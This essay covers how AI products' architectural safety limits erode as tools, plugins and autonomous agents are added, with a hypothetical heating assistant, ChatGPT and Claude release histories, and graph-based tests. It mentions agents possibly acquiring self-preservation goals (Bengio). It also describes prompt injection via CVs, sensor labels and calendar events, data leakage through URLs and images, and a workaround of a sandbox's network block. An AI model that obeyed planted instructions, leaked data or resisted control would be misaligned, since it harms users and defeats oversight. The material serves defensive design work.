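# Keeping Architectural Safety Commitments Intact as AI Products Gain Features

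## What an architectural safety commitment is

An architectural safety commitment is a stated limit on what an AI model can cause, based on how engineers build the system around the model, not on how the model behaves. For example, a company might state that the model in its product cannot write to a customer's database or operate a machine, whatever text it produces. Such limits are possible because a language model by itself only produces text. When OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023, it pointed out that this text may contain useful instructions, but another process is needed to follow them. Whoever builds that process decides what the model can affect.

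Maintaining the limit is harder than setting it. As products gain integrations, plugins and autonomy over successive releases, each addition may introduce a new process that acts on the model's text. A limit that held at launch can therefore stop holding without anyone deciding to drop it.

A hypothetical building assistant reads sensor data from 40 buildings and suggests heating settings. An operator looks at each suggestion and, if it seems right, types the setting into the control system by hand. The vendor tells customers that the assistant cannot change the heating. In the first release this is literally true, because the model has no software connection to the heating controllers and no password for them.

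Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes working with a tool-less model in much the same terms: the model suggests the steps and "you become its hands". Granados complains that the user loses time to coordination and checking. The complaint is fair, and a product team that hears it from operators has a legitimate reason to remove the manual step.

### How a model comes to act

A model acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read from or act on another system. The program that runs the conversation, called the client, gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the client passes the call to a server. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes back to the model. A tool for the building assistant might take a building's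 number and return its current temperature. Connectors and plugins are packages that supply tools, usually for one outside service such as a calendar.

Many products make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits and over 950 servers in Claude's directory of connectors.

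*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically based on its understanding of the conversation. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. A server's list of tools may also change over time, so a model can gain new capabilities while the product around it stays the same.

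*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something external, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. In this account, tools define the actions an AI system can take. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can't access a user's Google Drive files until the user enables any one of three tools: a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code-execution tool with access tokens.

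Write access is the ability to change data or settings in a system outside the conversation. An actuator is a component that acts on the physical world, such as a valve, a motor or a heating controller. The two overlap because, in a modern building, a program often moves a valve by writing a new number into a table of settings.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies distinguish passive AI from active AI. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical processes, and the agencies include building management systems. Passive AI makes recommendations that people can feed into their ordinary procedures for making changes, while active AI directly influences control. The agencies urge caution with active AI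 because problems can escalate before operators notice them. One of their worked examples is a maintenance-prediction system with read-only access to plant data, which is similar to the building assistant's first release.

Security engineers have long had a rule for how much access to grant, called least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, gives privileged programs fewer chances to interact in unintended ways, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

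A commitment differs from least privilege, which ties access to the product's job and so permits more access as that job grows. Once the building assistant's job includes applying settings, least privilege permits write access to the heating. A commitment sets a limit on access that stays the same when the job changes, until someone with the authority to change the limit does so.

### What each kind of limit guarantees

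Most limits on AI products are not architectural, and the differences show when the model errs or when someone deceives it. People usually deceive a model through prompt injection, in which text in the material it reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

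Programmers can fix a similar weakness in databases by making the database engine treat supplied data strictly as data. David C doubts that the same fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and has no separate channels for instructions and data.

Now suppose a contractor can edit the free-text labels on the building assistant's sensors and writes into one of them an order to set every building to 30 degrees.

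A vendor's usage policy tells customers what they may do with the product, and it binds people. The contractor may have broken it, and the vendor can close an account or go to court, but the policy has no effect when the model reads the label. Saltzer and Schroeder classed contracts as "external mechanisms", along with ignorance and barbed wire fences, and granted that these may supply some of the protection a system needs. They work by deterring people who can foresee a penalty, and a model that has misread a sensor can't foresee one.

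A system-prompt instruction is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, such as a line telling the model never to recommend more than 22 degrees. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. But such instructions don't guarantee the model's behaviour, because the developer's line and the contractor's label both reach the model as text and, according to David C, nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them.

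Trained behaviour is what the model tends to do because of its training, including any tendency to ignore planted instructions. The maker can offer a measured rate of how often such instructions succeed, which depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

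Later models resist attacks far better. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Trained resistance therefore has real value, and this level is good enough for many uses. But these figures are still rates, measured against the attacks that the testers tried. If 2.0% carried over to a thousand installations, each facing 15 attempts, attacks would succeed in about twenty of them. The vendor also has to measure again for each new model and each new setting.

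An architectural commitment prevents one particular outcome even when the model makes a mistake. In the first release, the model may follow the contractor's label completely and write an order to heat all 40 buildings to 30 degrees, but nothing receives the order. In a product that uses MCP, calling a tool the server does not offer returns an "unknown tool" error. David C recommends relying on safeguards of this sort, which are deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), contain no language model and constrain what the system can do. He thinks filtering out malicious text beforehand is not enough.

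The guarantee is narrow because the assistant can still display a bad suggestion, and a tired operator can still type it in. Stein notes more generally that misaligned or erroneous agents without action tools cannot act themselves but can deceive users. Restricting access does not improve the suggestions, so trained behaviour still matters for their quality. The guarantee also holds only to the extent that the engineers built the system as intended, and Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even systems designed for security contained flaws that made it possible to bypass the intended limits.

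Some features look architectural but aren't, such as the labels that MCP lets a server attach to its tools. One label marks a tool as read-only, but a server can apply it to a tool that deletes the user's files. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls these labels hints, as opposed to contracts, which are enforced. For anyone who needs a guarantee, it recommends network controls or sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment.

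A confirmation box is harder to classify. It is a gate, meaning a person or program that every action must pass before it takes effect. If the software blocks every action until someone approves it, the blocking is architectural, but the judgement behind each approval is only as good as the attention of the person who clicks.

### Three ways a commitment ends

The people responsible for a limit sometimes decide that it no longer suits the product, say so, and give customers the chance to adjust. OpenAI left room for this in 2023 when it called the lack of internet access in ChatGPT's code sandbox "the right initial tradeoff". Revising a limit openly is legitimate, and a vendor that never revised any would probably keep some after the reasons for them no longer applied.

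A commitment can also end because a new path leads around the original barrier, even though the barrier is still in place and passes every test. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol describe how this can happen when users combine tools. They write that the risk of a tool that searches emails depends on the other tools in the session. Their example is a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server brought the text to the model, and a separate code-execution tool gave the model a way to carry out the instructions. Someone who had reviewed the calendar connection alone would have had no reason to object to it.

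The slow version is called permission drift, in which a system's effective access grows over time without anyone weighing the total. Software engineers use a related term, architecture erosion, for the widening gap between a system's intended structure and what its developers have built. Both are easy to miss. A commitment is a negative claim, and Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to prove one, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They added that unwanted access paths go unnoticed because people don't try them in normal use.

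In the remaining case, the written commitment stays the same while practice changes. CISA and its partners warn that staff can come to rely too much on automation, with less oversight and less awareness of what the plant is doing, and that they may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. After a year of good suggestions, the building assistant's operator might type in each number without reading the sensor data. Whether the commitment has then ended depends on what it promised. If it promised only that the model has no write access, it still holds, because the model still has no connection to the heating. But customers may well have understood that promise to mean that a person judges every change, which is no longer true.

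The three endings have to be detected in different ways. An open revision appears in the vendor's own announcements and records. To find a bypass, someone has to map everything the system can reach, including the parts that nobody thought were relevant to heating. When an operator stops checking the suggestions, nothing in the software changes, so an engineer would have to watch the operator work, or compare the suggestions with the settings and ask why they never differ.

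### The building assistant's five releases

The building assistant changes as follows.

- **Release 1** reads sensor data from 40 buildings and suggests heating settings, which an operator enters by hand.
- **Release 2** adds a one-click button that applies a suggestion.
- **Release 3** adds a plugin for a ticketing system, the software in which an organisation logs faults and requests and tracks the work on them.
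- **Release 4** adds a code-execution tool, with which the model can run programs that it has written.
- **Release 5** adds scheduled overnight runs with no operator.

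## How AI assistants moved from reading to acting, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT has publicly gone through most of the same changes as the building assistant. Between March 2023 and November 2026 it gained plugins, tools that write to other systems, a less restricted environment for running code, and scheduled tasks that run while the user is away. OpenAI announced most of these changes but did not always mention the limits they removed. In one case, an outside programmer discovered the change by using the product.

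### ChatGPT's first limits

OpenAI ran two of the first plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter, and set a hard limit on each. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages. Submitting a form usually takes a different kind of request, so the model could read about a flight but not buy the ticket through the browser. OpenAI wrote that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. One remaining risk is leakage, because the model can put information in the web address it requests, where the site's owner can read it.

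The code interpreter let the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI imposed this limit to keep generated code from having unintended effects in the real world. It conceded that this "initial tradeoff" made the sandbox less useful.

ChatGPT could already act in other ways. Twelve outside companies, including Expedia and Slack, had built their own plugins. OpenAI said that plugins could take "safe, constrained actions", such as booking a flight or ordering food, when a user explicitly asked. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent emails. OpenAI responded by rolling plugins out gradually, restricting risky behaviour and letting users choose which plugins to enable. Even in 2023, therefore, the GET-only rule limited only ChatGPT's browser.

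Few people seem to have wanted the plugins that could take actions. In *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*, the programmer Simon Willison relayed a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins had not yet found a market. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day, but there was no outside company's plugin that he regularly used. OpenAI later retired these plugins, and in 2026 it reused the name for packages of apps and instructions.

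By July 2024, Nico Ritschel had found a way around the sandbox limit. He built a custom version of ChatGPT that installed Python packages from the internet, which Willison had thought impossible. Custom versions could call outside services, and a service could return up to ten files, which ChatGPT saved on the same disk that the sandbox used. Ritschel's service split each package into pieces small enough to return, and he instructed the model to join them. The firewall still blocked every connection from inside the sandbox, so testing it would have revealed nothing wrong.

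### Clicking and writing in 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that controlled a browser on a remote computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its users were no longer limited to GET-only browsing, since clicking a submit button sends whatever request the site expects. OpenAI announced the product prominently and replaced the old limit with human checks. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, and to hand control to the user to enter passwords and payment details.

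Unlike the GET-only rule, those checks depend on the model. A browser that asks for confirmation before significant actions will still submit an order form without asking if the model fails to classify that as significant.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, combining Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal for running typed commands. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists the terminal as a sandbox with limited network access. So OpenAI had kept a network limit on the agent's code after dropping the equivalent limit on its browser.

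In September 2025 OpenAI added developer mode, which lets users connect ChatGPT to any remote MCP server, including servers with write tools. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode*, the built-in tools had until then mainly read or fetched data. With developer mode, ChatGPT could write to a company's databases or update tickets in Jira, a ticketing system like the one the building assistant connects to in release 3. OpenAI's documentation, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and warns that mistaken writes could destroy data.

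As a safeguard, ChatGPT asks users to confirm each write by default. It uses a tool's read-only label to decide whether a call needs confirmation, and it treats an unlabeled tool as a write. This is a sensible guard against careless developers, but it does little against dishonest ones because the label is only a hint from the server. Users can tell ChatGPT to remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, though OpenAI advises doing so only for applications they trust to make further changes without asking.

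### A sandbox change that nobody announced

In January 2026 Willison asked ChatGPT about air quality in Los Angeles and noticed an unfamiliar tool in its activity log. He investigated and reported his findings in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026). ChatGPT could now run Bash commands, which can do almost anything a person can do by typing at a computer. It could also install packages from the main public collections for Python and JavaScript, and download files from the web into the sandbox. All of this also worked in a free account.

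Willison found no documentation and could date the upgrade only to the previous few months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) have no entry for it, though they record changes as small as a new keyboard behaviour on Android. In March 2025, Willison had reported an earlier case in which OpenAI enabled the code interpreter for more models without a release note at the time.

The technical limit had changed less than the new abilities suggest. Programs in the sandbox still could not open their own connections to the internet. The sandbox installed packages through a proxy, a server run by OpenAI that fetched them on its behalf. The download tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Willison tested this by having the model build an address containing extra data, as a deceived model might do to leak a user's private information, and the tool refused it.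 He thought the design was probably safe but wanted to see whether it would survive a more determined attack by a specialist.

OpenAI replaced a complete block on internet access with two narrow openings, one for packages and one for downloads, each restricted in software. That is better engineering than replacing the block with an instruction to the model. But packages and downloads also bring strangers' text into the sandbox, where the model may read it. A company that had told its auditors "code in ChatGPT has no internet access" now had to qualify that statement, but there was no release note to alert it to the change.

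### Smaller steps and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI announced most of its later changes in 2026, often as short entries among unrelated improvements. The table lists five from its release notes.

| Date in 2026 | New ability | Limit that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | New write actions in apps such as Notion and Dropbox | Existing users had to reconnect the app first |
| 8 April | Sending email from shared Outlook mailboxes and changing shared calendars | The user's own Microsoft permissions |
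| 8 June | Sending email through Gmail or Outlook from inside a chat | ChatGPT wrote a draft, and the user chose whether to send it |
| 17 June | Scheduled tasks that check connected apps for changes | At most one run per hour |
| 18 June | A setting for how often ChatGPT asks before using apps | The least strict option still asked before important changes |

None of these entries is alarming by itself, and several of the limits are good. OpenAI published the last entry in the same list as World Cup updates and help with pronunciation, but it matters most for anyone relying on confirmations because it lets users have fewer of them.

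Organisations also gained agents that keep running when users are away. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) describes shared agents for tasks such as writing reports and responding to messages, within permissions the organisation sets.

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released on 9 July, combined many of these abilities. It can work across a user's apps and files for hours, and can start on a schedule or in response to an event. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes three kinds of safeguard: users approve important actions, administrators restrict tools and sensitive actions, and a second AI model reviews important actions involving connected tools before they happen.

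ChatGPT Work removed the 2023 sandbox's restriction on internet access, but the launch post mentions network access only among the settings that administrators can configure. Willison pointed out on 27 July that switching the mobile app from Chat to Work lifted the restriction. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026) summarises his fuller test a month later. He had to ask the agent for a list of its tools, which came to 223, and he found no explanation from OpenAI of how it defends Work against prompt injection.

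Large customers could get the agent without choosing it. According to OpenAI, Work was off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces during a two-week preview, then turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out.

On 25 August OpenAI let ChatGPT Work's cloud browser sign in to websites so it could, for example, fill in passport renewal forms. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that the browser explicitly could not do this before. OpenAI announced the change clearly and added several safeguards, which MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes. A second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and then the user types the password into a form that the agent's model can't see. By default the agent must ask before using any website, and consequential actions need a separate confirmation.

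These measures protect the password well but do less to protect the account, because the session can stay open for later tasks, and an agent doesn't need the password while it is open. The feature was also unreliable at launch. The MacStories reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac, and some sites blocked the login.

The same day's notes introduced tasks that start when an email or Slack message arrives. A user has to set up such a task, and actions that require approval wait for the user. But once the task exists, anyone who can email the user can cause the agent to run.

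Ordinary chat kept its tighter sandbox throughout, and since June any logged-in user has been able to turn on Lockdown Mode, which restricts network features further. It is unclear how long Chat and Work will have different sandboxes. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has confirmed that the two will merge by the end of 2026. OpenAI will then have to decide which sandbox the merged product gets.

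In May, when OpenAI first let some users connect their bank accounts, it wrote that ChatGPT "cannot move money, pay bills, place trades, file taxes". On 13 November it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for purchases. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent has no access to the real card number. These are strong protections, and the bank connection may be as limited as it was in May, since Wallet is a separate feature. But the May statement was worded as a limit on ChatGPT, so a customer who took it literally would now be mistaken.

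### Claude and Copilot

Anthropic took Claude in the same direction. According to Willison's posts, it added a tool for running JavaScript in 2024 and a sandbox in which Claude could create and edit files in September 2025. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, followed in January 2026. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Cowork could by default send web traffic only to a set list of domains. This default is stricter than the open access in ChatGPT Work. In August, Anthropic made automated review of actions the default for most plans in Claude Code, its programming agent.

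Anthropic has tightened limits as well. Claude's web-fetching tool could at first follow links in pages it had already fetched. Anthropic removed this ability after a researcher showed that it could leak personal details, and Willison reported the change in July 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a comparable weakness in May, when its agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images that sent data to an outside website when the user opened the message.

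### Evidence from 177,436 tools

Release histories show what vendors offered. To find out what people install, Stein collected public MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery. Filtering 73,338 candidates left 19,388 verified servers, which offered 177,436 tools in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

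Action tools rose from 27% of total tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They make up only 36% of published tools, so people install them disproportionately often. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or computer. The evidence for that explanation is weaker, because human checkers agreed with only 72% of the model's labels of tools as general-purpose or narrow-purpose.

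This study measures use by downloads, and Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers. Someone may download a server without an agent ever calling its tools. The count also excludes the ready-made connectors in products such as claude.ai. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, and Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

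The action category is also broad. It includes running code in a sandbox, so ChatGPT's sealed interpreter of 2023 would have counted as an action tool. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The 65% is therefore not the share of tools that do something consequential in the outside world.

Stein's study is good evidence that developers' use has shifted towards acting. But Stein recorded each server only once, so the study also cannot show how many products began as read-only and later gained write access.

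Public servers may indicate which features users will request next. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a calendar tool in claude.ai and eight months before OpenAI offered one in ChatGPT. A product team could watch the public servers for its own field and decide in advance which of those abilities it would refuse to add.

### Do acting products win?

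Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, predicted this shift in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Some people had proposed keeping AI safe by building only tools, systems that compute and advise while humans act. Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to outcompete such tools. First, a human who has to read and carry out every suggestion is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will have an advantage over one that doesn't. Second, an agent learns better because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to try and how to use its computing time. If this is right, a vendor that keeps its product advisory will eventually offer worse advice as well as slower service.

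The market of 2026 offers some support for the economic argument. Ethan Mollick dropped Google's Gemini from the list in his popular guide to choosing AI products. Willison attributes the omission to Google's lack of an established rival to products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. Latent Space reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, together passed 10 million users within about three weeks of Work's launch.

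That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. More than 5 million people a week already used Codex when Work came out, and OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.6, on the same day. The plugins of 2023 could also act, but they failed to attract lasting use. Customers apparently want products that act well, and many still want a person involved. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

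*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes the best-known case for holding back. They fear that highly capable agents could acquire unintended goals, including self-preservation, and that people might then permanently lose control of them. Their alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. Neither part is supposed to have goals of its own in the world.

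In case others keep building agents, Bengio and colleagues propose that a Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. This answers part of Branwen's argument, because a non-agentic system can be valuable in a market full of agents, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage of keeping a human in the loop.

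Their proposal also requires more than an architectural commitment does. The building assistant's first release needs no new science, because it can use an ordinary model with standard training.

The strength of the competitive pressure depends on the job. In trading, where prices move in milliseconds, a product that waits for a person to type is close to useless. Buildings warm up over hours, so a heating suggestion loses little value if an operator enters it twenty minutes later. The vendor's main disadvantage is the time an operator spends entering suggestions for 40 buildings, so the first request it gets will probably be for something that saves typing, such as the one-click button in release 2.

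## Writing the commitment so that it can be tested

When operators ask for the one-click button, the vendor has to decide whether it would break the commitment. If the sales material says that "the model never has direct write access" to the heating, two engineers could disagree. One would say the button breaks the commitment because the model's number now enters the control system without anyone typing it. The other would say the model's access is still not direct, because a separate program does the writing.

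The second engineer is right about the wording. No model has direct write access to anything, because another process always carries out the action. The commitment as worded is therefore literally true even of ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours changing a user's files. To rule anything out, a commitment has to cover changes that a model causes through other programs.

"The model" is vague too, because a product may contain several. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) assumes that any two AI agents that can communicate can influence each other. Even an agent that only assigns tasks reads the results, which may contain planted instructions. If the building assistant's model could instruct a second model that controls the heating, the sentence would still be true of the first model.

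"Write" includes saving a new temperature setting. But an assistant could also heat the building by recalibrating a sensor to read two degrees low, because the controllers would respond to the false reading. Parisel adds the power to approve, because an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to grant access to someone else.

The word "access" doesn't specify whose account an action uses. If the button works through the operator's logged-in session, the model's number reaches the heating even though the model has no password for the controllers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

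A commitment that a product will "never" do something may also hold for only one edition. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, Copilot Cowork can post messages in Teams and search a whole organisation's files when the user signs in with a work account, but not with a personal one. Testing a limit on the personal edition would therefore reveal little about the work edition.

### A rule with five parts

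A testable version names the actor, the operation, the resource, the gate and the scope. For the building assistant it could read:

> No language model in the product (actor) may cause a change, through any program or account (operation), to the settings, schedules, sensor calibration or valves of a connected building's heating (resource), unless an operator has seen and approved that change (gate). The rule covers every edition, customer and release, including trials and scheduled runs (scope).

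An engineer can test this commitment without predicting how the model will behave. She assumes the model produces whatever text would do the most damage, then checks whether the heating can change without an operator's approval. If even one route allows that, the system breaks the commitment.

The word "approved" in the rule also settles the argument about the button, because a click counts as approval. If the wording were "entered by hand", release 2 would break the rule. Either choice is defensible, but the vendor should make it when writing the rule, before a customer is waiting for the feature.

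### The graph test

An engineer can check the commitment by drawing the system as a graph. The nodes are the models, tools, people, programs and actuators, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can cause a change in the second. The commitment holds if every path from a model to an actuator passes through the gate.

To test this, she deletes the gate and its arrows from the drawing. She then marks every model and follows the arrows from each marked item, marking whatever they lead to, until there is nothing new to mark. If an actuator is marked, the commitment fails. Let *G* be the graph, *M* its models, *A* its actuators and *g* the gate. The commitment holds if no member of *A* is reachable from any member of *M* in *G* − *g*.

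These are the important paths for two of the building assistant's releases:

- **Release 1:** model → screen → operator → control system → valve
- **Release 3:** model → ticket → maintenance software → control system → valve

Release 1 passes because the path stops at the screen without the operator. Release 2 also passes, as long as the program behind the button does nothing until the operator clicks it.

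Release 3 adds the ticketing plugin, which lets the model create tickets. Suppose the buildings' owner already runs maintenance software that reads new tickets and carries out some routine ones automatically, such as changing a heating schedule for a public holiday. The model can now change the heating by filing such a ticket. Deleting the operator has no effect on this path, so release 3 fails, even though the plugin has no connection to the heating and the original barrier still works.

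The failing path also suggests repairs. The owner could set the maintenance software to ignore tickets from the assistant, or the vendor could let the plugin read tickets but not create them.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates the same test. The program extracts a graph from software written in any of four common frameworks for building agents. It then deletes the nodes that represent human review and searches for sensitive tools that are still reachable. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows, and its checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

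Xavier and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows they had built, and 55% violated a policy requiring a human gate. This is evidence that the program finds such faults but, as they point out, not an estimate of how common the faults are in real products. They also distinguish the full test from a weaker one that only checks whether the graph contains a human reviewer anywhere. Release 3 would pass the weaker test because the operator still approves those suggestions that go through the screen.

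The test misses anything the drawing leaves out. A program that reads the assistant's own code would not find the maintenance software, which belongs to the customer, so the vendor has to ask each customer what acts on its tickets. The drawing also goes out of date. Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees may lapse if an agent's workflow changes while it runs and nobody repeats the check. The same can happen when an MCP server adds a tool.

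Permissions that can change are a harder problem. Parisel cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that, without restrictions on how permissions can change, it is generally difficult to decide whether someone could acquire a given right through a series of permitted steps. A cautious engineer can avoid most of this problem by treating the permission settings as a node and, if a model can change them, drawing arrows from that node to everything the settings could give access to.

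An engineer can also draw too many arrows. A technician who reads one of the assistant's tickets and adjusts a valve creates a path from the model to the heating that bypasses the operator. The vendor must either count her as a second gate or require such tickets to go to the operator first.

Parisel uses a similar graph to study how agents influence one another, and cautions that a path shows exposure but doesn't prove that anyone could use it. To keep the graph manageable, Parisel includes an arrow only if its potential impact reaches a threshold the organisation sets. That is reasonable for deciding which risks to examine first, but less suitable for a commitment, because a link that seems too minor to draw may complete a path.

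### Why reviewing features one at a time fails

The two components behind the failure in release 3 could each have passed a sensible review. Whoever approved the maintenance software knew that it carried out routine tickets, but only staff could file tickets then. The plugin was approved by people who knew that it could create tickets but not control the heating directly.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. With *n* integrations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 integrations make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. Twenty integrations also make 1,140 groups of three. Adding a 21st integration creates 20 new pairs, yet the team that reviews it sees a single feature. Most of the pairs are harmless, but reviewing the new feature alone can't identify the harmful ones.

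A product team with twenty integrations doesn't have to examine all 190 pairs by hand. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write to something the second can read. The team can generate the same kind of arrows for its integrations by listing what each one reads and what it can change. One search then finds dangerous chains of any length.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew long before language models that a new permission can make a correct program dangerous. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on the compiler's use, Tymshare later gave it permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, which also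 contained the company's billing records.

A user then named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records. The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file.

Hardy asked when the program had become wrong, since its code was correct when first written. He answered that it became wrong when Tymshare added the new permission. To notice this in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

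The maintenance software in release 3 is a deputy of the same kind. It carried out tickets correctly while only staff could file them, but became unsafe when the plugin let the model file them too. If the contractor's label contains an instruction to request more heat and the model follows it, the contractor gets to use authority that the owner meant for staff.

Tymshare first tried letting the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A user could then no longer make the compiler write to the billing file by typing its name.

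Semgrep, a security company, expects AI agents to create more confused deputies, and its *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for these agents. Capabilities would help, but prompt injection can still trick a language model that holds two of them into using the wrong one. The testable rule therefore covers "any program or account", so that authority the model borrows counts as much as its own.

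### Rules about combinations

Two well-known rules for AI agents identify dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it out. Removing any one prevents the theft.

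Users often create the trifecta by installing tools from different sources, but a single tool can supply all three parts. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and make changes that others could see. External communication is the hardest of the three to recognise. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

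Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's personal details, so it asks the user to confirm every booking and can't visit web addresses it has made up. An agent can also change properties partway through a session, for instance by losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

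Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his trifecta covers only data theft, whereas "change state" also covers harm such as deleting files. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe, although it can do harm without any private data.

The building assistant illustrates his objection. The contractor's sensor label is untrustworthy input, and a new heating setting changes state. If the vendor decides that room temperatures are not private and heating is not a "sensitive system", the Rule of Two lets the assistant run the heating unsupervised. If heating counts as sensitive, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. The vendor's rule avoids this ambiguity by naming the heating.

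Meta's rule also applies to a single session, while a path can cross several. An agent might read hostile text in one session and save a summary that a second agent with more access later reads. Each session could satisfy the rule, but the graph includes the saved summary as a node on the path. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and notes that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

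Other critics would say such rules are becoming too strict. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's automated review in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. An Anthropic employee joked that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he didn't see how any automated review could catch a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to install.

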